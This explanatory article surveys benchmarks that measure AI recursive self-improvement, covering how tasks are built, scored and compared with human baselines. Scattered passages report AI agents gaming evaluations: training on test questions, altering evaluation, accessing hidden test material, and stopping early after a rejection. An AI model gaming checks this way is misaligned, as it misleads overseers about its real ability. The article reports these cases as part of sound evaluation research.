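# Benchmarks of recursive self-improvement in AI: how they are designed, what they measure, and why developers' internal scores are hard to check

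## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would a test of it have to show?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems improve how AI systems are built, so that each generation helps produce a better one. For most of the idea's history, people speculated about it in machines of the distant future. Since 2025, researchers and companies have tried to measure how close current systems come to it, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In these benchmarks, language models attempt pieces of AI research with little or no human help.

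Discussions of recursive self-improvement usually start with the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This last step is the weak one, because a machine may use up the easy improvements in designing its successor and leave that successor with a harder problem. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this case a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding.

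Recursive self-improvement remained theoretical for decades. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, was a design for a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved the rewrite useful. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that parts of the process are now ordinary engineering: models revise their own answers, train on data they have generated and rewrite the software that surrounds them. Use of the term has grown even faster than the practice. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that a search of the preprint server arXiv for the term and its close variants found 173 records up to 17 October 2026. Of these, 153 dated from 2026 and 106 from the last seven weeks of that period.

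### Degrees of self-improvement

People often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some leading companies apply the term whenever AI contributes to building models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, while others reserve it for AI that does the work alone. There are three degrees between these two definitions.

At the lowest degree, AI helps human researchers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that this has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. At the second degree, AI carries out whole research tasks that a person has specified. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached this point with an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined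 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, which would put it between the second and third degrees. At the third degree, AI builds its successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term RSI only for this degree and says the company has not reached it.

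The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp, and a finer scale helps. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks involved in research at a leading AI company and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development. The company's explanation of "leading", as reported by the Los Angeles Times, nearly matches level 4. Even if Claude led a much larger share of the work in this sense, that would still be the second degree.

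Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and found that in nearly all of them, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, judges each change while people audit the outcome. They also distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it may also change the standard. Because a benchmark is a fixed outside standard, whatever an agent achieves on one counts as bounded self-refinement.

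### How a language model is made, and what an agent could change

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To build one, developers first collect text and code, filter out the worst of it and decide how much of each kind to use. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. It assigns probabilities to what might come next in a passage, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. The algorithm repeats this across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues a text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. In post-training, developers make it useful by showing it examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well. Throughout, they compare versions of the model to decide what to keep.

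The last part is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model is an agent when it works in a loop with tools such as a terminal, taking many steps towards a goal, rather than just answering one question.

An agent could in principle work on any of these parts. It could clean or write data, change the model's architecture, replace the training algorithm, design graders for post-training or write better evaluations. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), a set of four such research tasks, adds the systems engineering that keeps training running. The harness is the easiest part to work on because it consists of readable text and code, and an agent can edit even its own. A full pre-training run is the hardest because each attempt ties up a great deal of expensive hardware.

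This inventory leaves out the decision about what to try. OpenAI sorted its agents' work by Epoch AI's six phases of research (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and found growth in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. A benchmark that supplies the goal and the metric doesn't test whether an agent can choose them itself.

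### Three claims and the evidence for each

Suppose an agent receives a model, works on it for a day and returns a version with a higher score. Someone might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the agent can improve some model, that it can improve a model as strong as itself, or that the improved system will be better at making the next improvement.

Testing the claim about *some* model requires only a baseline and a held-out test. The baseline is the starting model's score before the agent has changed anything. The held-out test uses data that the agent has not seen and could not tune its work to. In the post-training task of the Vals RSI Index, for instance, agents start from a Qwen model with a baseline of 35.38%, and the final score comes from 126 held-out finance questions.

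The held-out test matters because selection alone can raise a system's score without improving the system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop that tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts a change whenever its noisy score beats the best so far. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the loop will on average accept about four useless changes and report a score increase of about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. The expected gain on fresh data is zero. They also examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI and found that 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection. The grader also needs to be independent of the judge that guided the search, because new questions will not remove biases the two share.

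Showing that an agent can improve a model *as strong as itself* is harder. The agents in the Vals task work on a separate, weaker model, which a strong agent can improve simply by writing good training material for it. This transfers ability to the weaker model without making the best available system any better. To support the second claim, an experiment has to start from the agent's own model or an equal one and rule out help from anything stronger. It also needs a demanding baseline, because many skilled people have already tuned the recipe behind a developer's best model. Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment on the leading commercial models because the companies keep the weights private.

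In 52 of the 90 studies, the system that ran the loop modified part of itself, such as its weights, memory or harness. But a better harness can make an agent more capable without changing the model inside it, so anyone claiming self-improvement has to specify whether the model or the harness improved.

The process is recursive only if the claim about *the next improvement* is true, and a rising curve of scores cannot establish that claim. Both the system and its improver (the procedure that proposes changes) change from one round to the next, so a larger gain may come from either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two starting systems that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first system's score and 0.8 to the second's. If an early improver works on the first system and a later one works on the second, the later improver looks far better, although the two are equally good.

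The remedy is a swap test, in which researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors on an independent test. Of the 26 studies in the audit that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 made this one. Many systems could not pass a swap test even in principle. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) observes that the improvement procedure is almost always a fixed program, so "nothing improves the loop". A fixed procedure can still produce repeated gains, and some experiments test for them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), for example, requires repeated gains within one run, at a fixed evaluation budget and on unseen tasks. Evidence of Good's explosion would have to go further, with a series of swap tests in which the later improver's advantage keeps growing after accounting for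 all the resources used.

### Why one benchmark falls short, and why people want the scores anyway

No single benchmark could test all of this. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two. Tests since then have begun to cover ideation, but a realistic test of the higher levels needs working codebases, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep theirs private, and public ones may already be in a model's training data. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) also cites cost, since research at a realistic scale needs more computing hardware than most test designers can afford. Duration is another limit, because RSI is a claim about successive generations of systems,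 and a benchmark run typically covers a few hours or days of work on one of them.

Forecasters want the scores because their alternatives are worse. Epoch AI explains that they have mostly extrapolated proxies, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and then guessed at what level research would become automatic. Policymakers worry about secrecy. The workshop's participants thought research could accelerate enormously inside a company with few outward signs until its systems were in use, and public information about this depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer. A benchmark is reproducible, and it can give early warning because an ability appears before people adopt it widely. Developers need measurements to apply the capability thresholds in their own safety policies, and OpenAI has argued that the law should require companies to track their progress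 towards RSI publicly.

It is doubtful how much the numbers would settle. Toner and colleagues found that participants who expected an explosion and those who expected a plateau both held assumptions that let them explain away contrary results. If a model fails at some task, those expecting a plateau see a lasting bottleneck, while those expecting an explosion see poor tooling that someone will soon fix. The participants nonetheless agreed that better indicators would be highly valuable.

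### From engineering tests to tests of RSI

The first benchmarks in this area were not designed to measure RSI. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports that research groups chose tasks piecemeal, picking those that seemed intuitively relevant: software engineering, optimising a training run and implementing machine-learning methods. CORE-Bench, another early test, requires a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. By Anthropic's account, success rates on it rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. PostTrainBench tests work closer to building models. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that it gives an agent ten hours on a single graphics processor to post-train a supplied model, with free choice of data and method.

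Tests explicitly aimed at RSI followed in 2026, and most of them cover one part of the process. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) asks agents to improve the training algorithms in ten research codebases. RSIBench-Data, as *RecurSciBench* (2026) summarizes it, concerns the synthesis of training data. *RecurSciBench* itself examines whether experience from earlier scientific tasks helps an agent with new ones. *Singularity-Bench*, from November 2026, argues that restricting what an agent may change can reduce AI development to adjusting the settings of an existing system, leaving the agent no chance to find a larger improvement elsewhere. Its designers therefore give agents responsibility for the whole job. This makes scoring harder, because the more an agent may change, the more the designers must verify before they can accept a higher score as evidence of a valid, better system.

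## How is such a benchmark built and scored?

Most benchmarks of AI research follow the same plan. An agent receives something that already works, such as a model or a training program, along with a measurable goal and limited time and hardware. It runs its own experiments and submits one finished product. The designers then run that product on data the agent has not seen and convert the result into a score. Vals AI's RSI Index is a useful example because it applies this plan to four quite different tasks and its published figures are detailed enough to infer how the scoring works.

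### The starting point and the goal

In the index's compression task, the agent writes a program that shrinks enwik8, a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, without losing any of the text. The result is measured in bits per byte (BPB), the number of bits in the compressed version for every byte of the original. An uncompressed file has a value of 8, and lower is better. The language-model training task uses the same unit, but there the agent edits a small training program so that the resulting model predicts Wikipedia text better, one byte at a time. Bits can measure prediction because the higher the probability a model gives the actual next byte, the fewer bits it takes to encode that byte. A probability of one half takes one bit, and one quarter takes two.

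In the harness engineering task, the agent works on an automatic judge that grades AI-written web applications. The judge is a harness around the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The agent may change the judge's prompts, tools and memory, but not the model, and tries to make the judge's verdicts agree more closely with existing labels. In the post-training task, the agent tries to post-train a Qwen model to do better at financial analysis, as measured by Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a set of questions about company filings of the kind that entry-level analysts answer.

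Giving the agent working code to start from provides the designers with a baseline and saves the agent from using its budget just to get something running, but it also steers the agent towards one kind of solution. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) therefore supplies no starting code for its 20 tasks, which come from 17 machine-learning papers. The agent gets a problem, a dataset and a metric, and the weakest valid solution scores zero.

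Requiring a numerical target excludes a good deal of research. For *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn published papers into tasks of this type. A paper qualified only if it had a numerical objective, a metric that a script could compute, a method that didn't need too many resources to run, and a few other properties. Of the 10,800 papers screened, 2,117 qualified.

### Limits on time and computing

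The table gives the limits for each task in the Vals index, the three fixed points of its scale, and the leading result. The H100 and the RTX PRO 6000 are Nvidia graphics processors.

| Task | Limits | Baseline (score 0) | Reference (0.5) | Theoretical best (1) | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 24 hours, one H100 | 2.92 BPB | 1.2435 BPB | 0.6 BPB | Claude Fable 5.2: 1.2505 BPB, score 0.50 |
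| Language-model training | 24 hours, one H100 | 1.3699 BPB | 0.85 BPB | 0.6 BPB | Claude Fable 5.2: 0.8232 BPB, score 0.54 |
| Harness engineering | 12 hours, no graphics processors | 50% agreement | 93.6% | 99% | GPT-6 Sol: 81.46%, score 0.23 |
| Post-training | 30 hours, sixteen RTX PRO 6000s, $100 of calls to other models | 35.38% | 59.42% | 99% | Claude Opus 5.5: 44.53%, score 0.35 |

The index itself is the plain average of the four scores. Claude Fable 5.2 averages about 0.38 and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.37.

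Equal limits stop an agent from winning just because it had more hardware, but the agents still cost different amounts to run. On post-training, costs ranged from $30 for Kimi K2.5 to $2,901 for Claude Opus 4.7, and both scored zero. Some other benchmarks also cap this spending. *ResearchGym* (2026) allows $10 of model use and 12 hours per run. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), in which agents design evaluations, allows three hours, $100 for the agent's own model use and another $100 for experiments.

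Agents often stop well before they reach the limit. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long projects that each ended with less than half the budget for model calls spent. In one, the agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automatic reviewer had rejected the paper. Vals AI avoids this by restarting each model in a loop until its time is up, and the operators of PostTrainBench manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early. Without such intervention, a benchmark score partly reflects the agent's judgment about when to stop, rather than only what it can do when kept working.

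The harness can also affect how much of a model's ability a benchmark elicits. Vals AI mostly runs each model in its maker's own product, such as Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, so each score depends on both the model and the harness. Wang and colleagues run all four of their models in Claude Code, which removes this difference but may favour the models built for it. *FML-bench* (2026) instead uses a single model, GPT-5.4, and compares six ways of organising its search for better solutions.

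### What the agent may look up

An agent with internet access may look up the answer instead of working it out. Vals AI therefore blocks all internet access in the compression and language-model training tasks, and in harness engineering it lets the agent reach only the service that evaluates its judge. The agent can still use what the model remembers from its training. For example, the leading compression programs relied on context mixing, an established technique that blends the predictions of many simple models, and the agents presumably knew it before they started.

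Post-training agents get unrestricted internet access, as a human researcher would. *ResearchGym* also provides literature search, web search and datasets. With internet access, an agent could download a better model and submit it, so the Vals task requires the submitted model to be derived from the one supplied. Vals AI publishes 27 sample questions for agents to practise on but keeps the test set private, because a model could recall the answers if test questions leaked into its training data.

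When a task comes from a published paper, the paper gives away the answer, so Wang and colleagues withhold both the paper and their own implementation of its method from the agent. In *EvalResearchBench*, agents build a test for AI models. Its designers withhold the target results and test access to the models until the agent has frozen its submission, so that the agent cannot fit the test to the expected ranking.

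### What it submits, and the clean re-run

An agent's own report of its score is weak evidence, partly because the agent has usually picked the best of many noisy measurements. Benchmark designers therefore collect the finished product and run it themselves. The ways an agent can still game the score depend on exactly what the designers collect.

In the compression task, the agent submits an archive that unpacks itself. Vals AI runs it in a clean environment, checks that it restores the original byte for byte, and counts the unpacking program and everything it depends on towards the size. Otherwise an agent could hide the Wikipedia text in the program and submit a tiny compressed file. This rule also means the task needs no hidden data, because any memorised text the program uses adds to the measured size.

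In the language-model training task, the agent submits a program, not a trained model. The evaluators use the program to train a model from scratch three times, for 30 minutes each, with random seeds the agent has not seen, and take the median result on hidden text. The agent therefore gains nothing from a lucky seed or from weights it trained for longer than the rules allow.

The judge from the harness task is also tested on new applications. While developing it, the agent sees only overall agreement on 12 applications, not which verdicts were wrong. The final version then runs three times on 24 other applications with 205 graded steps. This separate test is necessary because a judge that looks strong in development can do poorly on new applications. GPT-6 Astra settled on a judge that reads source code, which looked strong in development but scored only 67.80% on the new applications, below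 the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

For post-training, an agent submits a set of weights and the settings for generating answers, which may include a prompt. Claude Opus 5 found that the supplied model left out a required argument in roughly 84% of its early document searches, wrote training examples to correct this, and reached 42.20%. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two add-ons to the model, rejected both because the answers had not improved, and reached 39.99% by submitting the original weights with better instructions about finance. That was sound judgement and within the rules, but Fable 5.1 received a post-training score of 0.28 for a model with no new training.

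Of 27 entries, 18 scored below the unmodified model. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 242 scripted examples to make 2,500, checked the result mainly with simulated tools, and returned a model that scored 3.54%.

The checks can themselves be faulty. Wang and colleagues found that 79% of the tasks they accepted had needed at least one repair. An AI model sorted the repairs by type of fault. Of these repairs, 66% involved checks that could not detect the failure they were meant to catch, and 54% involved checks that examined a different copy of the code. In the finished tasks, the evaluator loads the hidden data into memory and deletes it from the disk before running any code the agent wrote. Agents still accessed hidden material or another run's graded record in 22 of 480 chains of attempts. Excluding those chains changed no model's median score by more than 0.006.

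### From a result to a score

Averaging bits per byte with the percentage of finance questions answered correctly would be meaningless, so designers first convert results to a common scale. Wang and colleagues do this linearly. If the starting solution scores w and an idealised target scores u, a result v becomes (v − w)/(u − w). In one of their tasks, estimating the weather from partial observations, the starting program has an error of 1.786 and the target is 1.156. The source paper's method has an error of 1.390, which converts to a score of 0.63.

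Vals AI uses a logarithmic scale with three fixed points: 0 for the baseline, 0.5 for the reference and 1 for the theoretical best. The following formula is an inference from the published table, which it fits:

s = [ln(B/x) / ln(B/T)]^p

Here B is the baseline, T is the theoretical best and x is the agent's result. On the two tasks that measure accuracy, all three are error rates. The logarithm gives equal proportional improvements equal weight, so cutting errors from 40% to 20% counts as much as cutting them from 20% to 10%. The exponent p then adjusts the scale so that the reference scores exactly 0.5. Vals AI's next milestone is a score of 0.6, which it intends to represent a gain comparable to a major human-led advance. The formula also reproduces the results Vals AI lists for that milestone.

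On three of the tasks, p is between about 1.08 and 1.26, so it bends the scale only slightly. It bends the scale much more on the post-training task, where the baseline error rate is 64.62%, the reference is 40.58% and the theoretical best is 1%. On the logarithmic scale, the reference is only 11% of the way from the baseline to the best, so raising it to 0.5 takes an exponent of about 0.316. That exponent also raises gains smaller than the reference, the smallest by the largest factor.

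Claude Opus 5.5's result was 44.53% correct, or 55.47% errors. This gives a ratio of logarithms of 0.0366, which the exponent turns into a score of 0.35. GPT-6 Astra's result was 35.46% correct, 0.08 percentage points above the baseline, which gives a ratio of about 0.0003 and a score of 0.08. Opus 5.5 improved the model by more than a hundred times as much as Astra did, but its score was only a little over four times as high. If the score rose linearly from the baseline to the theoretical best, the two would have scored 0.14 and 0.001.

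### How much of the score is chance

GPT-6 Astra's gain of 0.08 points is far too small to count as an improvement. If the graders marked each of the 126 questions right or wrong, a score of 35% would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. The true figure is probably smaller because *Finance Agent v2* gives partial credit (though an answer that fails an essential check gets nothing), the evaluators average three runs, and the original model answers the same questions. Even so, one more correct answer in one of the three runs would add 0.26 points, over three times Astra's gain. Opus 5.5's gain of 9.15 points is about twice the 4.3-point estimate, and I expect most of it to remain if the test were repeated.

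Two features of the scale let such noise raise an agent's score. A result below the baseline counts as zero, so bad luck is not penalized, while good luck raises the score along the steepest part of the curve. An unchanged model that tested two points too high would score 0.21 for post-training, but the same two points in harness engineering would score 0.01. That 0.21 would add about 0.05 to the overall index, where only 0.03 separates eighth place from fourteenth.

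Each agent attempted each task only once, so repeating the final test does not capture all the variation due to luck. On a second attempt, an agent might have pursued a different idea early on. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation by running six agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The runs tended to diverge very early, and small differences at that stage grew into different strategies. A research project of 12 to 30 hours probably gives runs more opportunity to diverge.

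Small tests add to the problem because their scores vary more from run to run. The developers of the Arabic-language model *Jais 3* (2026) ran each version three times on each benchmark, and scores on a 100-question test had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 0.2 or less on the large tests. For tests run once, Vals AI's usual error bars account for variation between questions but not between random seeds or prompts. The index also lists identical results and costs for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on both compression and language-model training, which separate runs would be very unlikely to produce.

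The obvious remedy is to run every agent several times, as *FML-bench* does with three rounds per task, but this is expensive. Claude Opus 5.5's single post-training attempt cost $540 in model use and took 30 hours on sixteen processors.

### What to compare the agent with

The reference sets the exponent, so a different reference would change every score on the task. Vals AI uses several kinds of reference and acknowledges that they are not a uniform measure of the strongest human performance.

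For language-model training, the reference score is 0.85 bits per byte (BPB), from a 64-layer model that Al-Rfou and colleagues published in 2019. Three agents have now beaten it. Their task was harder in one respect, because their programs train for half an hour on one H100, whereas the paper reports 175 hours on an early Google chip. But they could draw on seven more years of published research, and the best submissions combined known components, including rotary position embeddings, which did not exist in 2019. Beating the score therefore shows that an agent can use later discoveries well, but gives much less evidence about whether it could have made them.

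The program that holds a current record may not be the best one on the file a benchmark uses. The compression reference is a neural compressor by Fabrice Bellard that heads the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, but that ranking uses enwik9, a file ten times the size of enwik8. Bellard's *NNCP* gives enwik8 figures for a rival program, CMIX, that work out at about 1.205 BPB with the program included, which beats the reference's 1.2435. Claude Fable 5.2 has practically drawn level with the reference but is nearly 4% behind CMIX.

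In harness engineering, the 93.6% reference is the highest agreement between two human annotators, so it measures how consistently people judge these applications. No engineer spent 12 hours trying to build a better automatic judge, so nobody knows whether a good engineer would have reached 70% or 90%. The post-training reference is the 59.42% of questions that a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, answered correctly. That score doesn't show whether anyone could bring this particular Qwen model to the same level in 30 hours.

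Wang and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison. A separate AI agent reads the source paper and rebuilds its method within the task's limits, and the rebuilt method's result serves as the reference. At least one of their four models beat this reference in 68 of 120 tasks. However, the rebuilt method may be worse than the original because an AI agent rebuilt it within a small computing budget. Lupidi and colleagues compare agents with the best published result and check by hand that the metric and the data match. Their agents beat the published result on 4 of 20 tasks.

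The most informative reference score comes from giving human experts the same task and the same limits, though this also takes the most work. The model for this approach is RE-Bench, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published in 2024. It has seven machine-learning engineering environments, and METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts at them by 61 experts. The comparison between agents and experts depended on the time limit, which a single reference score would have hidden. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, because they gained more from the additional time.

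Success rates on RE-Bench have since risen from 1% for o1-preview to 38% for GPT-5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's logs and counts each run as a success or a failure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original measurements of AI ability took people eight hours or less, and that faster progress requires new ones. Longer tasks require much more expert time for the human attempts. Those in RE-Bench took 568 hours in total, and the same number of attempts at the Vals post-training task, at 30 hours each, would take 2,130.

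Newer comparisons with people have therefore stayed small. TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, tests how well agents design experiments and interpret the results. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), 24 human experts set the baseline on its eight tasks, with at least two experts per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. With as few as two people on a task, the human score depends heavily on who they were. The low cost per attempt also doesn't show whether the model and the experts had the same time and hardware, the condition that made RE-Bench's comparison useful.

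## Can agents train a model on their own?

Agents can already post-train a small language model from start to finish without human help. The result is usually better than the model they started with but worse than the post-trained version its developer released.

### From raw data to a finished model

An agent begins post-training by assembling data. It can download public collections of questions and answers, write its own, or have a model generate many answers and keep those that pass a check. It then usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on these example answers. It can follow this with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and makes its successful attempts more probable. Another option is preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. During training, the agent saves copies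 of the weights, called checkpoints, then compares them on a test and submits one.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes one such run step by step. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve the base model Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It found a public dataset of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove any that matched HumanEval's functions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, the job hit a time limit 38% of the way through. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and added a missing file that the finished model needed to load. The retrained model solved 28.7% of the problems, while the base model had solved none of the 20 it tried. With 48 minutes left, Opus began a last round of training, which raised the score to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model calls.

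Opus measured its progress on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems. An agent that compares checkpoints this way chooses between them partly by how well they do on the final test questions, so its score is probably a little too high even if it doesn't cheat.

Post-training became the usual task for tests of RSI mainly because it is practical. Rank and colleagues estimate that ten hours on one H100 costs at most about $30. Established benchmarks already measure the abilities that post-training should improve, so the results can be scored numerically. Post-training is also a real part of building a model and has brought large gains in reasoning, tool use and following instructions. Developers often release a model in two versions, before and after their own post-training, which gives benchmark designers a ready-made baseline and reference result.

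### One known target and ten hours

PostTrainBench pairs each of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with each of seven benchmarks. For each of the 28 pairs, an agent gets one H100, internet access and ten hours to train the model. It knows from the start which benchmark the model will be scored on, but receives no starting code or training data. The rules forbid it to train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model. Some agents broke these rules, and any run that an automatic reviewer flags gets the base model's score.

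The table gives the March 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent at the time, averaged over the four base models. The third column is for untrained models that see a few solved examples before each question.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
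| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| HealthBench-Easy (health advice) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

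The weighted average gives more weight to benchmarks with a smaller gap between the untrained and official models, so closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. By this measure, Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap. The next two agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, scored 21.6% and 21.4%, a difference within the variation between repeated runs.

Much of that gain did not require training. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, scored 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing would get 25%. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt fixes many of these errors and raises the untrained models' overall score to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's entire lead over that figure comes from BFCL, where a model has to produce a function call in exactly the right form. On the other six benchmarks combined, the models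 that Opus 4.6 had up to ten hours to train scored slightly lower than the untrained models given examples.

Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Matching the official models would probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or a new method.

Scores have risen quickly towards that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, or 47% of the gap. In August 2026 AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench*, a web page that lists models by score and price, listed Kimi K3 at 36.6%. That would be two-thirds of the gap and past the easy stretch, but such a listing is weak evidence that the run followed the official protocol.

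The harness accounts for some of these differences. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex but 7.7%, barely above the untrained models, in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Several groups have since raised scores by giving agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes two of these systems. AutoTrainess splits the job into stages for planning, data, training and evaluation, and DataMaster records each attempt at preparing data so that the agent can reuse what worked. *TrainExplorer* (2026) notes that AutoTrainess's interfaces build in human expertise about training, so any gain is partly due to people.

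RSI-Dojo produces large numbers of post-training tasks so that developers can train a model on records of agents doing them. If this becomes common, rising scores on PostTrainBench will partly reflect practice at tasks of the same form and will be harder to interpret as a sign of general research ability.

### Whether agents change course

An agent that raises a score may have found better data, better settings or a better method, and a total score doesn't separate these. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) isolates the effect of data by giving all agents the same training service and evaluation and letting them control only what the model trains on. Results did not improve steadily as the agents received feedback, so the agents were not consistently using it to choose better data.

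In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found a similar weakness in strategy, which the agents rarely changed. They define a strategy as a combination of training algorithm, data source and sequence of training stages. Everything else, such as the learning rate or the format of the examples, counts as execution. In 900 of the runs the agent launched at least one training job. From one job to the next in the same run, the strategy changed in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%.

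The opening strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code began by fine-tuning all of a model's weights in 72% of cases, while in 90% of cases Codex began by training only a small number of weights. Even on AIME 2025, where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of cases.

Sticking with one strategy may be reasonable, since ten hours is short, changing methods takes time, and the standard recipe may be the best one available. Lim and colleagues therefore tested whether it hurts agents' results, using Opus 4.6, the base model Qwen3-1.7B and three of the benchmarks.

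In one experiment, researchers gave the agent a journal for its results, a library of practical advice on training, and a second agent that examined checkpoints and suggested changes. With this help, it closed 75% of the gap to the official model, compared with 49% without. But it acted on all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the agent recorded in its journal that supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping, and the second agent repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning. The agent wrote the reinforcement learning program but never ran it. Extra computing didn't change the pattern either. On AIME 2025, about 14 million additional tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) produced one more correct answer.

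In another experiment, Lim and colleagues had a person tell the agent to switch strategy partway through a run. They compared the result with a run in which the agent continued on its own from the same checkpoint with the same remaining budget. Switching gave a better score on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points, so the agent was able to carry out a better strategy than the one it followed on its own.

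Lim and colleagues conclude that agents fail to reconsider a strategy once they have chosen it. The intervention doesn't quite isolate this failure, because the person also chose the new strategy, and part of the gain may come from choosing well. The recommendations that agents ignored are better evidence, because in those cases the agent already had a specific alternative. It's less clear how far the finding extends to newer models. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in preliminary runs but kept to Opus 4.6, because the newer models' results varied too much or the models trained on test data.

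### What a broader goal reveals

Agents have sometimes beaten the official models on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's own version scores 67%. Another run brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the version from its developer, Hugging Face. But the agents were training for one test, while Google and Hugging Face were building general assistants. PostTrainBench evaluates each submitted model only on its target benchmark, so damage to the model's other abilities would not affect the score.

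In autumn 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion weights. Their task was to make the strongest model they could, rather than to aim at a single target. Each agent had 144 hours, 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster of 64 processors, and $300 for its own model calls. The agents knew that hidden tests and human judges would decide the result, but not which tests.

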